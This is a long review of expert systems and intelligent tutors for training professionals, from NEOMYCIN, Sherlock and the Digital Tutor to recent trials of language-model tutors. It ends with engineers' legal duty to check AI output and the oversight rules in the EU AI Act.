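In *NEOMYCIN*, Clancey and Letsinger describe a new version of the medical program MYCIN that they built for teaching. They use a MYCIN rule about alcoholism to show what was wrong with the original. Under this rule, if the infection is meningitis, it is bacterial, only circumstantial evidence is available, the patient is at least 17, and the patient is an alcoholic, then the cause may be the bacterium Diplococcus. The rule gives all five conditions the same form, although they serve quite different purposes.

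| Condition in MYCIN's rule | Its purpose | How NEOMYCIN represents it |
|---|---|---|
| Meningitis, and bacterial | Makes the program settle general questions before specific ones | A family tree of diseases, and a separate strategy for searching it |
| Only circumstantial evidence | Gives alcoholism more weight when there are no laboratory findings | Rules for weighing different kinds of evidence |
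| At least 17 years old | Stops the program from asking whether a child is an alcoholic | A fact about the everyday world |
| Alcoholic | Provides the actual evidence | A link to the disease, with the cause behind it |

The cause is that alcoholics tend to breathe in their own secretions, which carry bacteria from the mouth to the lungs. A student who knows this can remember the rule more easily and see that the patient's age has nothing to do with the bacteria.

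NEOMYCIN's strategy rules contain no medical terms. When two suspected diseases develop in different ways, one rule makes the program ask a question that will distinguish them. Clancey and Letsinger based the strategy partly on the teaching of a Stanford physician, Tim Beckett, who told students to ask a few general questions before "zeroing in". They found that his best student reasoned this way. This shows that a student can follow the procedure, but the best student might have reasoned well under any teacher.

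NEOMYCIN also covered more of the diagnosis. It could start from a headache and fever, and its possible diagnoses included causes other than infection. MYCIN started with a patient whose doctor already suspected one of the infections that the program could diagnose. The user had to make that first judgement, just as a user of SACON had to know whether heat mattered.

This work took many hours with the physicians who had written the original rules, because nobody had recorded what each condition was for. Clancey also focused more on strategy and how knowledge is organised than on causes, which he called a "bottomless pit" of explanation. NEOMYCIN therefore showed students more about when to consider a rule than about why it holds. A firm that wants to teach from its own rule base would do well to ask the expert for the reasons while the rules are being written. Melosh could presumably have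 explained SACON's 0.7 in a sentence or two, but an engineer who inherits the program may have no one to ask.

### Do experts follow rules at all?

Clancey assumed that the rules were worth learning once they were properly organised. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, both at the University of California, Berkeley, thought that experts do not work by rules.

In *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition*, Stuart Dreyfus describes how he and his brother thought people learn. An instructor gives a novice rules based on features that anyone can recognise, and the novice follows them "just like a computer following a program". A learner driver, for instance, may change gear whenever the car reaches a certain speed. After years of practice, the same driver changes gear without looking at the speedometer or thinking about it. The stages between novice and expert are advanced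 beginner, competent performer and proficient performer.

The objection to teaching from an expert system runs as follows:

1. Experts mostly respond to a situation directly, on the strength of long experience, and do not apply rules to it.
2. The rules they give when a programmer asks for them are therefore not the source of their skill.
3. A student who learns those rules will become competent but not expert.

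Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus applied the argument to medicine. They accepted that experts deliberate when they have time, but said experts do this to improve their intuition, not replace it. In a 1998 lecture at the University of Houston, Hubert Dreyfus added that MYCIN succeeded only because its narrow field required no common sense, and that experts are rarely aware of how they function.

Clancey's experience partly bears this out. When he asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, they very often could not, or their answers came slowly and tentatively. Some of the reasons they taught were also false. Medical students had long learned that bacteria "eat" glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Researchers later discredited the explanation, but the sign is still useful. (A false reason is fine as an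 aid to memory. It is less safe as a guide to when the rule can be broken.)

However, Clancey thought that the central link in most rules, such as the one between burns and Pseudomonas, was an association that physicians do make. In his view, experts had left out the reasons and the strategy but had not invented the rule. The second step of the objection is therefore too strong.

The conclusion also depends on assuming that learning stops with the rules. A learner can start with rules and stop relying on them after gaining enough experience. *Interview with Hubert Dreyfus* (1996) attributes much the same view to the Dreyfus brothers themselves, saying that a beginner may need rules to reach competence but must then move beyond them to become an expert. If so, the important question is whether a tutor provides the experience as well as the rules.

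GUIDON taught only through cases, but it presented them as typed facts that someone had already sorted into MYCIN's categories. The student read that a patient was seriously burned and never had to judge how serious a burn was. An engineer taught this way from SACON would learn what follows from a relative stress of 0.8, but not how to look at a drawing and sense that a part is carrying too much load.

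Many useful checks, including the hand calculation for the Sleipner wall, require only competence. Rules also help a checker persuade other people. An experienced engineer who feels that a roof looks wrong may be right, but a contractor with a deadline will want a reason. But the Dreyfuses thought that bureaucratic societies may weaken expertise by relying too much on explicit calculation. An office that accepted only objections backed by a rule would teach its best engineers not to raise any others.

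### INSOLVE: a map and timed explanations

An expert system can also convey an expert's way of organising facts without stating any rules. Arnold and colleagues tested one method with INSOLVE, an expert system for accountants who take over companies in financial distress. The accountant must decide whether to keep the company trading, sell it or close it down, and in about half of cases is liable for any losses while trading continues. Arnold and colleagues wanted to know whether a better design could prevent the loss of skill that their theory of technology dominance predicts.

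INSOLVE uses 25 pieces of information to judge whether a company is viable. The researchers asked 14 experts to arrange these on a computer screen, with related items close together, and converted the distances into a single network of links, the expert map. One version of INSOLVE displayed this map beside its questions, and another listed the same items alphabetically.

They also varied how users got explanations. Some users had to select them, which people seldom do if it takes effort. Others automatically received definitions, then the rules INSOLVE had used, and finally its overall strategy. INSOLVE could also justify its rules with examples and causal relationships, but the automatic sequence left these justifications out. It therefore explained when a rule applies but not the reason for it, which is what a doctor needs to know to judge when to break the tetracycline rule.

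With two kinds of screen and two ways of providing explanations, there were four versions. The participants were 67 Australian accountants with one to three years' experience of insolvency work, and the training covered decisions that such people do not normally make until they have at least five. It lasted three days:

1. On the first day, participants arranged the 25 items themselves, worked through two cases without INSOLVE, and learned to use the program.
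2. On the second day, they used it on four increasingly complicated cases.
3. On the third day, they used it on two more, arranged the items again after lunch, and repeated the first two cases without it.

In most cases, participants in all four groups made a recommendation before they consulted INSOLVE. They then revised it, wrote down their reasons, and learned what the manager in charge had decided and why.

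Arnold and colleagues scored each participant's arrangement from 0 to 1 by how closely it matched the expert map. They regard a score above 0.3 as strong agreement. The experts' agreement with one another was 0.588.

| Version of INSOLVE | Participants | Similarity before | Similarity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 12 | 0.212 | 0.197 |
| Expert map | 13 | 0.248 | 0.272 |
| Automatic explanations | 20 | 0.230 | 0.248 |
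| Both | 22 | 0.238 | 0.274 |

After adjusting for initial scores, Arnold and colleagues report p = 0.01 for the map and p = 0.10 for the explanations, and describe both effects as significant. These p-values appear to be one-tailed, meaning they count only differences in the predicted direction. The usual two-tailed test gives about 0.03 for the map and 0.20 for the explanations. The evidence for the map is therefore moderate, and the apparent benefit of the explanations could easily be due to chance.

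The group with both the map and explanations did better than the average of the other three groups (p = 0.05, again one-tailed), but practically no better than the group with the map alone (p = 0.96). Arnold and colleagues suggest that the two features together may have been too much to take in.

The map result has a more basic problem, because the people who improved most had spent two days looking at the map the researchers then scored them against. They could have grouped two items from memory without knowing why they belonged together. Arnold and colleagues cite studies in which arrangements like these predicted later performance, but that link may not hold for people who have seen the answer. An improvement from the explanations would have been more informative, because they did not show anyone the map.

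The researchers also did not assign people to versions at random. Each training session used a single version, and firms sent staff to whichever session suited them. The people in a session shared a room and a timetable, so an apparent difference between versions could be a difference between sessions. The final gap between the map group and the group with neither feature was 0.075, but 0.036 of it was already there on the first morning.

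No group trained on the same cases without INSOLVE, so the experiment cannot show whether even the best version taught people more than ordinary practice would have. The group with neither feature ended slightly below its starting score, despite three days of cases and feedback. That may mean the plain system taught its users little, or that the score leaves out much of what people learn from cases. The drop was small compared with the differences between individuals.

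Above all, a person's map does not show how well they make decisions. An accountant could group the facts as experts do and still close a company that should have kept trading. The two cases that participants repeated without INSOLVE could have tested this, but Arnold and colleagues report no scores for them. Many participants said these cases seemed very simple the second time, which is unsurprising because they had already worked through them once.

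An engineering firm could run a stronger version of this experiment with a structural program. It would randomly assign graduates to work through the same cases using the program with a map, the program without one, or no program, then give everyone an unaided test on new problems.

### Predictions without reasons

INSOLVE could explain its advice, but many newer decision aids give only a prediction, from a model that even its makers cannot easily understand. Natali (2025) suggests that AI systems could help train clinicians if designers built them to maintain clinical judgement. Ordinary predictive models are not built for this, but people might still learn from them by comparing their predictions with the evidence.

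Bauer, Nofer and colleagues (2022) tested this in *The Effects of Discontinuing Machine Learning Decision Support* by giving 291 people in Britain an online puzzle that looked like an investment game. In each round, the market was either high or low, and four "experts" gave opinions about which it was. One expert was right 80 per cent of the time when the market was high but only half the time when it was low, and another was the reverse. Participants did not know this, but they could work it out because they saw the true state of the market after every decision.

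Everyone played 12 games of five rounds each. For the first six games, about half the participants also saw the predictions of a random forest, a model that combines the output of many small decision trees. The predictions were right about 85 per cent of the time and came without explanations. After the sixth game, the researchers removed them without warning.

| Correct decisions | First six games | Last six games |
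|---|---|---|
| With predictions, then without | 71.7% | 61.9% |
| Never had predictions | 60.2% | 65.1% |

Participants who had the predictions did much better than those who practised alone, but did worse once the predictions were removed. This was a failure to learn rather than deskilling, since nobody had known the puzzle beforehand.

The gap of 3.2 percentage points is small, and it is less certain than the reported p-value of below 0.01 implies, because the test treats every decision as independent even though each person made 30 of them in the last six games. The gap also shrank from about five points in the seventh game to about one in the twelfth, so the people who had received predictions largely caught up once they had to decide without them. Over all 12 games, they got 66.8 per cent of decisions right, compared with 62.7 per cent for the others.

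People who had played six games with the model's predictions had apparently learned something, too. In their first game without predictions, they made the right decision 61.3 per cent of the time. People who never had predictions scored 55.6 per cent in their first game and 66.1 per cent in their seventh. By this rough comparison, people learned about half as much from six games with the model as from six games without it. The group with the model may also have learned from the experts' opinions and the feedback, which both groups saw, rather than from the predictions.

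The users did not learn when to overrule the model. Over the first six games they overruled it less and less, including when it was wrong. This raised their scores because the model was usually right, so the higher scores were not evidence of better judgement.

The experiment cannot show whether the missing explanations caused the harm, because no group received predictions with reasons. The harm may come from having any good answer at hand. The software developers who learned Trio with an AI assistant could have asked it to explain everything, but on average they still learned less than those without it.

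For about 18 participants, the model's first prediction happened to be wrong. These participants later overruled the model in 26 per cent of cases, compared with 20 per cent for its other users, and this made their decisions only slightly less accurate while they had the model. Once they no longer had it, they made the right decision 65.4 per cent of the time, about the same as people who had never used it, while the other users were right 61.4 per cent of the time. The difference between the two groups of users is not significant by the usual standard (p < 0.08), and 18 people is a very small sample. But the result agrees with the Berlin experiments, in which people who had seen the aid fail early checked it more carefully. Trainers could easily apply this by making a newcomer's first case one that the model gets wrong.

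## Tutors built for technicians: Sherlock and the Digital Tutor

GUIDON taught from rules that physicians had supplied for diagnosing patients, but other groups designed their programs for teaching from the start. An intelligent tutoring system sets problems, models what the learner knows and adapts its help to that model. Several early systems taught people to find faults in electronic equipment. Computers suit this subject because they can simulate a broken circuit and let students take measurements without damaging anything.

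Brown and Burton described a system of this kind, *SOPHIE*, in the 1970s. A student typed questions in ordinary English, asked for readings from a simulated faulty circuit, and proposed an explanation. SOPHIE then put the suggested fault into its simulation, repeated the student's measurements and compared the results. It could therefore check an idea against everything the student had measured so far, whereas GUIDON judged ideas by how far MYCIN had got with the case.

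### Learning to repair a test station

Sherlock taught technicians who maintained the electronics of the F-15 fighter. The US Air Force developed it in the 1980s with a research centre at the University of Pittsburgh. When a box of electronics seemed faulty, a crew took it out of the aircraft and sent it to a repair shop. A technician there connected it by cable to a test station, a large machine that sent the box the signals it would receive in flight and measured what came back. If a test failed, the fault could be in the box, the cables or the station itself.

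Faults in the station are the hardest to find, because most of what it does is invisible. They are also rare, so a trainee could wait a long time to see one. According to Parker's *Success in Tutoring Electronic Troubleshooting*, the shops' first priority was to keep planes flying, so the most experienced people did the difficult repairs and trainees missed the practice.

The Air Force also responded to the shortage of skill by giving technicians step-by-step procedures and equipment that diagnosed its own faults. Parker objected that no designer can foresee every fault, and that relying on such aids gives technicians "a false sense of security" and undermines the expertise they will need when the aids fail. Bainbridge made the same argument, and neither of them offers measurements to support it, but it explains why Parker's laboratory built a tutor instead of a better adviser.

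The first version of Sherlock contained 34 problems. A typical one went like this:

1. The student reads about a malfunction, sets the controls on pictures of the station's front panels, and runs the tests in the official manual.
2. A test fails, and the manual suggests a repair. The student tries it, and it rarely works.
3. The student works out which parts carried the signal during the failed test. One unit generates the signal, others route it through the cables to the box and back, and another measures it. This path limits where the fault can be.
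4. The student takes measurements along the path and replaces suspect parts until the fault is gone.

In the second step, trainees learn that authoritative advice can be wrong, and then have to find the right answer themselves. Most training leaves out this kind of practice.

A stuck student could ask for a hint, at up to five levels. The mildest recapped what the student had already done, and the most explicit explained in detail how to carry out the next step. An early hint might be a question about which relays a certain code was setting and how to test them, while a later one would specify the pins to measure. Sherlock interrupted only in certain cases, such as when a student was about to extend a circuit card without turning off a dangerous voltage.

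This version adapted to its students less than the definition of an intelligent tutoring system suggests. Every student got the same problems in the same order, and the program looked up measurements in a stored list instead of simulating the circuits.

Gott (1995), in *Cognitive Technology Extends the Work Environment and Accelerates Learning in Complex Jobs*, describes a successor, Sherlock 2, which gradually reduced its coaching as the student progressed and added a review after each problem. The student watched a replay of their solution, saw it beside an expert's, and could open a fuller version of the expert's solution with reasons for each action. Finally, the student criticised their own work using the principles of good troubleshooting, and the program compared this criticism with its own.

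### Two field trials

The Air Force tested the original Sherlock at two bases with 32 technicians with beginning or intermediate skills. Researchers paired technicians with similar scores and randomly assigned one of each pair to the tutor. Those 16 spent about 20 hours on it over three weeks, while the others continued their usual on-the-job training.

The trial measured outcomes with a spoken test in which technicians talked through how they would find a fault. The examiners did not know who had used Sherlock. Before the trial, the tutored group averaged 56 and the control group 53. Afterwards the tutored group led by about 20 points, and five to six months later by about 15. The tutored group, who averaged 28 months' experience, scored about the same as a group of skilled technicians who averaged 114 months.

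This is strong evidence by the standards of the field. The assignment was random, the test was unaided, and the delayed retest showed that the skill lasted, which none of the studies of critiquing systems measured. But the control group had no extra practice to match the 20 hours. The trial shows that Sherlock taught trainees more than three weeks of ordinary shop work did, where they seldom saw difficult faults. An instructor with 34 well-chosen problems on paper might have taught them as well.

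Gott reports a second trial, of Sherlock 2, at three bases. The trainees averaged 33 months' experience, and the experts, called masters, averaged 124 months.

| Average score after the trial | Control (23) | Sherlock 2 (18) | Masters (13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First spoken test | 59 | 95 | 85 |
| Second spoken test | 58 | 91 | 86 |
| Written test | 75 | 87 | 86 |
| Spoken test, unfamiliar equipment | 55 | 82 | 91 |
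| Written test, unfamiliar equipment | 72 | 80 | 88 |

A few people in each group did not take the tests on unfamiliar equipment. The tutored trainees outperformed the control group by 0.76 to 1.27 standard deviations, a very large effect for any kind of teaching.

The trainees scored higher than the masters in the spoken tests on the equipment that Sherlock 2 covered, but the masters did better on both tests when the equipment was new to everyone. The masters had evidently learned something in ten years in a repair shop that the tutor does not teach, so the claim that Sherlock replaces years of experience holds only for the kind of problem it taught. Still, the trainees also did far better than the control group on the unfamiliar equipment, so they had learned more than the faults of one machine.

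Gott's team also looked at how people reached their answers. Tutored technicians took about as many steps as the control group, but they made more of the difficult voltage measurements and replaced far fewer parts at random. Technicians tend to replace parts at random when they have run out of ideas. The two groups did not differ in unsafe actions.

The Air Force laboratory that sponsored the tutor also evaluated it in both trials, and worked in full partnership with the tutor's developers at Pittsburgh on the second. Gott does not sound neutral when she concludes that "a victory for successful learning" can be declared. The first trial used blind examiners, which reduced the risk of bias. For the second, Gott does not say how the researchers assigned people to groups or whether the examiners were blind. She acknowledges that the study did not vary individual features, so it cannot show whether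 the review, the hints or simply the practice made the difference.

Shute (1991) reviewed four tutors that had undergone controlled evaluation, including Sherlock, and concluded that they sped up learning without making the final result worse.

### The Digital Tutor

Sherlock supplemented training that technicians were already getting. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, wanted a tutor that would provide a whole course. It challenged its contractors to take new Navy recruits, typically straight from high school with no experience of information technology, and within 16 weeks make them better than sailors who had run the fleet's computer networks for years.

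The Digital Tutor's builders first looked for specialists who also excelled at teaching one student at a time, and recorded in detail what these experts knew. According to ZME Science, the experts then designed a 16-week course that human tutors taught. After that, the company Acuitus built software to do the tutors' job. This order let the developers see which explanations and problems worked on real students before putting them into a program. GUIDON's builders, by contrast, had started with a finished program and discovered later what it left out.

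The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research organisation that works for the Department of Defense, carried out the assessment. It published the data in Morrison and Fletcher's *DARPA Digital Tutor* (2012) and a fuller account in Fletcher and Morrison's *Accelerating Development of Expertise* (2014). The Digital Tutor's graduates competed with graduates of the Navy's standard course and with experienced technicians from the fleet. Much of the testing was practical. Teams at the naval base in San Diego tried to fix faults in a physical network with its own servers and in virtual copies of it.

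Teams from the standard course solved 33 of the 87 problems they attempted, or 38 per cent. The Digital Tutor's graduates did much better. *A Digital Tutor for Accelerating Technical Expertise* (Fletcher and Casebeer, 2014) reports that the graduates also outperformed the sailors with years of experience, so the tutor met DARPA's challenge.

IDA did not build the tutor, and Fletcher and Casebeer call the assessment independent. That is fair, though IDA's client and DARPA belong to the same department. A bigger problem is that the Digital Tutor differed from the standard course in both content and teaching method, so its graduates may owe much of their success to a better syllabus. The first version of that syllabus needed no software. IDA also wrote its test specifically for this assessment, and if the tutor's builders knew roughly what the test would contain, they could have favoured those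 topics. The experienced sailors had no such preparation and may have spent their years at sea on a narrower range of tasks.

The result is still impressive, because someone who can repair a broken network has a useful skill, whichever part of the course taught it. But the assessment is evidence for an expensive course that included a computer tutor, and it is weaker evidence for computer tutors in general.

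The main expense was expert knowledge, with nearly half of the project's funding spent on identifying experts and recording what they knew. This cost is the same however many people take the course, so such a tutor suits an employer that recruits many people steadily. If a tutor cost 20 million dollars, a navy that trained 10,000 people with it would pay 2,000 dollars per person, while an engineering firm that took on 20 graduates a year for ten years would pay 100,000 dollars per person.

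This may be why so few of these tutors exist, although Fletcher reports that participants in a 2017 workshop held by IDA and the National Academies thought the technology was ready for wider use. Ramachandran (2018) describes ITADS, a later and less ambitious Navy tutor, which gives recruits who have finished the classroom course a series of trouble tickets to resolve on a simulated network.

### How tutoring differs from advising

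An adviser program and a tutor program use knowledge differently, but they may contain much the same knowledge. The Air Force, for example, based one tutor on an expert system that helped technicians repair test equipment for the F-111 bomber.

| | Workplace adviser | Tutor such as Sherlock |
|---|---|---|
| Who solves the problem | Largely the program | The learner |
| Which problems come up | Whatever happens to break | Faults chosen and ordered for what they teach |
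| When help arrives | At once | On request, a little at a time, and less as the learner improves |
| What counts as success | A repaired machine | A learner who can do it without the program |

Each of the adviser's features makes sense in a repair shop. When a plane is waiting, the program should give the technician its answer rather than a hint. A technician at work also cannot be allowed to try a repair that might destroy expensive equipment, whereas a mistake in Sherlock damages nothing. Because the aims of repair and teaching conflict, the adviser is unlikely to double as a tutor for juniors who are told to learn from it as they work. The experiment with Trio gives little reason to expect otherwise.

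Critiquing systems fall between the two. The user has to act first, as with a tutor, but the problems are whatever comes up at work, and the help is permanent.

A single program could both advise and teach, at different times. An office might use its adviser on live projects and, for two hours a week, give juniors finished projects with the advice hidden. The adviser's makers would have to supply the hints, and someone senior would have to choose the projects. Good selection is much of what the Air Force paid for, since its researchers studied hundreds of technicians to find out where novices went wrong.

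### Tutors built on language models

A language model can discuss almost any school subject without anyone first writing rules for it, which removes much of the cost of building a tutor. It will also give the answer to anyone who asks, unless someone has set it up not to. Randomised trials have multiplied as a result. Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counted 52 studies that could show cause and effect in its November review, up from 20 in March.

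Two recent trials seem to contradict each other. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (October 2026), Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly gave some of 30 University of Maryland instructors a GPT-4o study assistant that drew on their course materials. Among sections of the same course, access lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. Across all 2,379 students, the drop was 0.29 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Students with access also participated much less in online coursework.

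The other trial took place in Sierra Leone. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports that half of 48 mathematics classes in 12 schools were randomly assigned to use Google's Gemini model in a mode designed to ask guiding questions. After eight weeks, those classes scored 0.26 standard deviations higher than the rest (95 per cent interval 0.03 to 0.49).

The Maryland assistant did little tutoring. By default it answered questions directly, and only two instructors finished the term with it set to guide students. About 74 per cent of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and under 1 per cent were for comments on the student's own work. In Sierra Leone, teachers set the objectives, had pupils work in pairs with Gemini, and led a discussion afterwards. Gemini asked a guiding question in 76 per cent of its messages and gave a direct solution in 2 per cent. Ghahramani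 (2026), in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, adds that requests for solutions fell from 25 to 10 per cent between the first week and the last.

The Maryland result does not show that answering harms students and questioning helps them, because hardly anyone used the assistant. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15 per cent of the students with access ever opened it, and about 40 per cent of those did so for a single session. If the whole fall of 0.29 came from these users, they would have lost 1.9 standard deviations on average, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 3 per cent. A few conversations with a chatbot could not plausibly cause so large a fall. With only 30 instructors, some of the gap may come from chance differences in how they taught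 or how strictly they graded. Instructors may also have changed their teaching once they had the assistant.

The Sierra Leone result is more believable, since pupils used the model for about 15 hours on average and an outside organisation, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and ran the tests. But Google was testing its own product, and the comparison classes went without the tablets, the work in pairs and the specially prepared lessons. Google says the teachers' part was as essential as the model's. Pupils who started ahead gained most, and the weakest gained almost nothing. Google estimates that a pupil one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45, and one the same distance below gained about 0.06.

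Other trials suggest that a well-designed tutor produces a modest benefit. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found that learning improved by 0.32 standard deviations in courses whose instructors had designed their own use of AI, measured mostly by supervised pen-and-paper exams. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found a gain that faded with time, and calculated an average gain of 0.19 across 14 other studies. Human tutoring programmes produce similar gains, averaging about 0.29.

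A study's findings about learning can depend on how it measures learning. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) randomly gave half of 153 students in a course on mathematical proof early access to an AI helper. Their scores on graded homework, which they did with the AI open, rose by 2.6 points. On a midterm exam without AI, they scored 2.5 points lower than the other students after adjustment, though this difference could be due to chance. The homework scores alone would have made the helper look like a success. A repair shop that judged an adviser by the machines repaired with its help would also be measuring assisted work.

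A coaching mode also doesn't help if students don't use it. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, followed 18 Tennessee schools in which pupils practised mathematics on Khan Academy with an AI tutor that coached them instead of giving answers. The pupils seldom used the tutor, and gained about as much as they would have from Khan Academy alone. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, found more promising signs when the tutor was part of an exercise that pupils could not leave until they had mastered it.

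### From classrooms to technical trainees

An employer can fix low use more easily than a university can. The Air Force had its technicians use Sherlock for 20 hours, and a firm can likewise make a tutor part of paid work. Trainees also have more reason to make an effort. Gott noticed that technicians took the faults Sherlock presented seriously because they saw experts in their own shop struggling with the same ones. The school trials may therefore understate what a good tutor could do for technicians.

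The larger effects in the Sherlock trials do not show that the older technology taught better. Most of the tests covered the equipment that the tutor taught, and even the tests on unfamiliar equipment called for the same kind of fault-finding, which trainees had little chance to practise elsewhere. A school mathematics examination covers far more, and pupils in the comparison group are learning mathematics too.

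In other respects, the school results are little evidence about technical work. A technician has to decide what to measure, whereas a pupil's equation already contains everything needed to solve it. Language models have also been trained on a great deal of school mathematics, but perhaps on nothing about a particular air force's test station or a particular firm's design practice. A novice would struggle to notice when such a tutor invented a plausible explanation. SOPHIE could avoid this by checking a student's idea against a simulated circuit, and a language model connected to such a simulation could do the same.

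A firm would therefore still have to supply the faults, either a simulation or a set of worked cases, and an expert's account of how to solve them. The language model might then write the hints and discuss the student's solution. This would save the programming, but the firm would still have to do the work that took nearly half the Digital Tutor's budget.

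## The engineer's professional and legal duty to check

Somebody has to take legal responsibility for a firm's designs. In the United States, state boards license engineers, and a licensed engineer must generally put a personal seal on the plans for a building or public works. The seal means that the engineer was in "responsible charge" of the work, having directed and understood it. This rule is older than AI, and it is the main legal reason US engineers have to check what a program recommends.

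### Responsible charge

States define the term slightly differently. Montana's *Standards of Responsible Charge for Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors* refer to the degree of control an engineer must keep, including personally making engineering decisions. Nebraska's rule on *Direct Supervision of Work* requires the engineer to have the authority to change or reject the work and to examine it continuously as it develops, so a single look at the finished drawings would not be enough.

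The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors (2024) explained its revised rule, which requires the engineer to have full professional knowledge of the work and control over it. The board's lawyer, quoted in North Carolina Construction News' *Law*, warned that an engineer could no longer satisfy the rule by hiring employees and supervising them poorly. The engineer must also keep records of the supervision.

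Such rules cover both parts of human oversight by requiring the power to control the work and the ability that comes with professional knowledge. Ability is harder for a board to verify. In its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025), the North Carolina board expects engineers who use AI to be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions and to keep records of the program's inputs and outputs. They remain fully responsible however much of the work the AI did. Such questions would test an engineer's understanding reasonably well, but a board is most likely to ask them after a complaint, when the structure may already have been built.

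### The ethics case

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) Board of Ethical Review issues opinions that advise engineers but do not bind the state boards. Its *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, Case 24-2, concerns an experienced environmental engineer, "Engineer A", who had to write a report on a groundwater contaminant and to design changes to groundwater infrastructure at the same site. The mentor who had reviewed A's drafts was now retired, so A used AI for both tasks.

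For the report, A gave an AI program the client's information, checked the key facts in its draft against journal articles, and searched online to check that the wording was original. For the drawings, A used a newly released AI drafting tool that A had never tried, gave the result a cursory review, and adjusted a few things to suit the site. The client found the report satisfactory apart from minor edits, but found that the drawings had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features that local regulations required.

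The board reached three conclusions:

1. The use of AI for the report was partly ethical. A knew the subject and had checked the text thoroughly, but had put the client's private information into an open tool without permission and left out technical citations.
2. Using AI for the drawings was not unethical in itself, but A had failed to maintain responsible charge over the tool and its output, and that was unethical.
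3. A had no duty to tell the client about the AI unless the contract required it, although the board advised engineers to consider doing so when AI plays a significant role. (The board's discussion is stricter than this conclusion, since it treats the AI's contribution as one that the code of ethics obliges engineers to credit.)

The board compared the AI to an engineering intern. An engineer who gives an intern a problem should set out guidelines and constraints, challenge the intern's recommendations, and understand the result before accepting it. In a 1990 case, the board had approved of computer-aided drafting on similar terms. In a 1998 case, it condemned an engineer who had bought a CD-ROM that promised to let anyone design a highway by pointing and clicking. Engineer A was competent to do the work, unlike the buyer of the CD-ROM, but did not check it properly.

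The opinion leaves some doubt about whether a thorough check would have been enough. NSPE defines responsible charge as active engagement "from conception to completion", and reviewing finished documents does not count. Read literally, this definition means that an engineer who let a program produce a whole design and then verified every dimension would still break the rule. Yet the board accepted that the report was under A's direction and control largely because A had reviewed it carefully afterwards.

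The literal reading is demanding, but like answer-first designs, it gives engineers something to compare the result with, because they have set the constraints beforehand.

The board also treated the errors in the drawings as a sign that A had not reviewed them enough. That was fair here, because A had barely looked at them. In general, though, errors are an unreliable sign of insufficient review, because people can look at all the evidence and still miss an error, as some did in the Berlin experiments.

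### What the professional bodies advise

In *Policy Statement 573*, adopted in July 2024, the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) states that AI "cannot be held accountable" and cannot replace an engineer's training, experience and judgement. In an ethics column, ASCE (2025) added that over-reliance on AI may tempt engineers to take on work beyond their competence.

The state boards belong to the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which writes a *Model Law* (2023) and model rules for them to adopt. In 2025 the council issued Position Statement 6.10, which the Idaho board sent to its engineers with a letter, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026). Under the statement, engineers must not use AI to practise outside their competence and must perform "independent checks" on its output before using it. The methods,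 data sources and assumptions should be clearly documented.

An independent check is the right thing to demand, but the statement does not define one. An engineer might think that asking a second AI assistant is enough, even if both would make the same mistake. The Idaho board told its engineers that the statement was not part of state law or rules, so it is guidance for now. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors took a similar approach in an advisory, describing AI as a tool that state law does not directly ban.

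PEGNL, the engineering regulator for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, issued its *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026). The guideline supports the "responsible, transparent, and confident use" of AI and gives examples of appropriate and inappropriate uses.

NSPE goes further, arguing in a position statement that people who design, deploy or oversee AI systems that directly affect public safety should meet the same standards as licensed engineers. This would at least require overseers to pass an examination at some point. NSPE represents licensed engineers, who would gain work from such a rule, but that does not make the proposal wrong.

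### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the companies that make AI systems ("providers") and on the organisations that use them ("deployers"). Its strictest requirements apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reprints with the rest of the amended Act, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the design must enable the overseer to:

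- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much, which the Act calls "automation bias";
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override its output;
- interrupt the system and bring it to a safe halt.

Most items on this list concern what the overseer has the means to do, but the one on automation bias concerns the overseer's state of mind. The Berlin experiments suggest that a warning alone is weak protection against that bias. Article 14 requires neither practice with a failing system nor evidence that overseers catch errors.

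Article 13 may help overseers more. It will require developers to state in a high-risk system's instructions how accurate the system is and which known or foreseeable circumstances could affect its accuracy.

For remote biometric identification systems, the Act requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. It has no similar rule for structures, although engineers already use independent checks.

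Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The compliance guide *EU AI Act Article 4 AI Literacy Deployer Obligations 2026* argues that a deployer cannot do this without first giving its staff a basic understanding of AI.

Article 4 makes such understanding, or "AI literacy", a duty for all providers and deployers, whatever the risk of their systems. It originally required them to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", sufficient literacy among their staff. In July 2026 lawmakers weakened this duty to lighten the burden on companies, particularly small ones. Under the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), providers and deployers need only take measures to support the development of literacy, and nobody has to guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of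 any individual".

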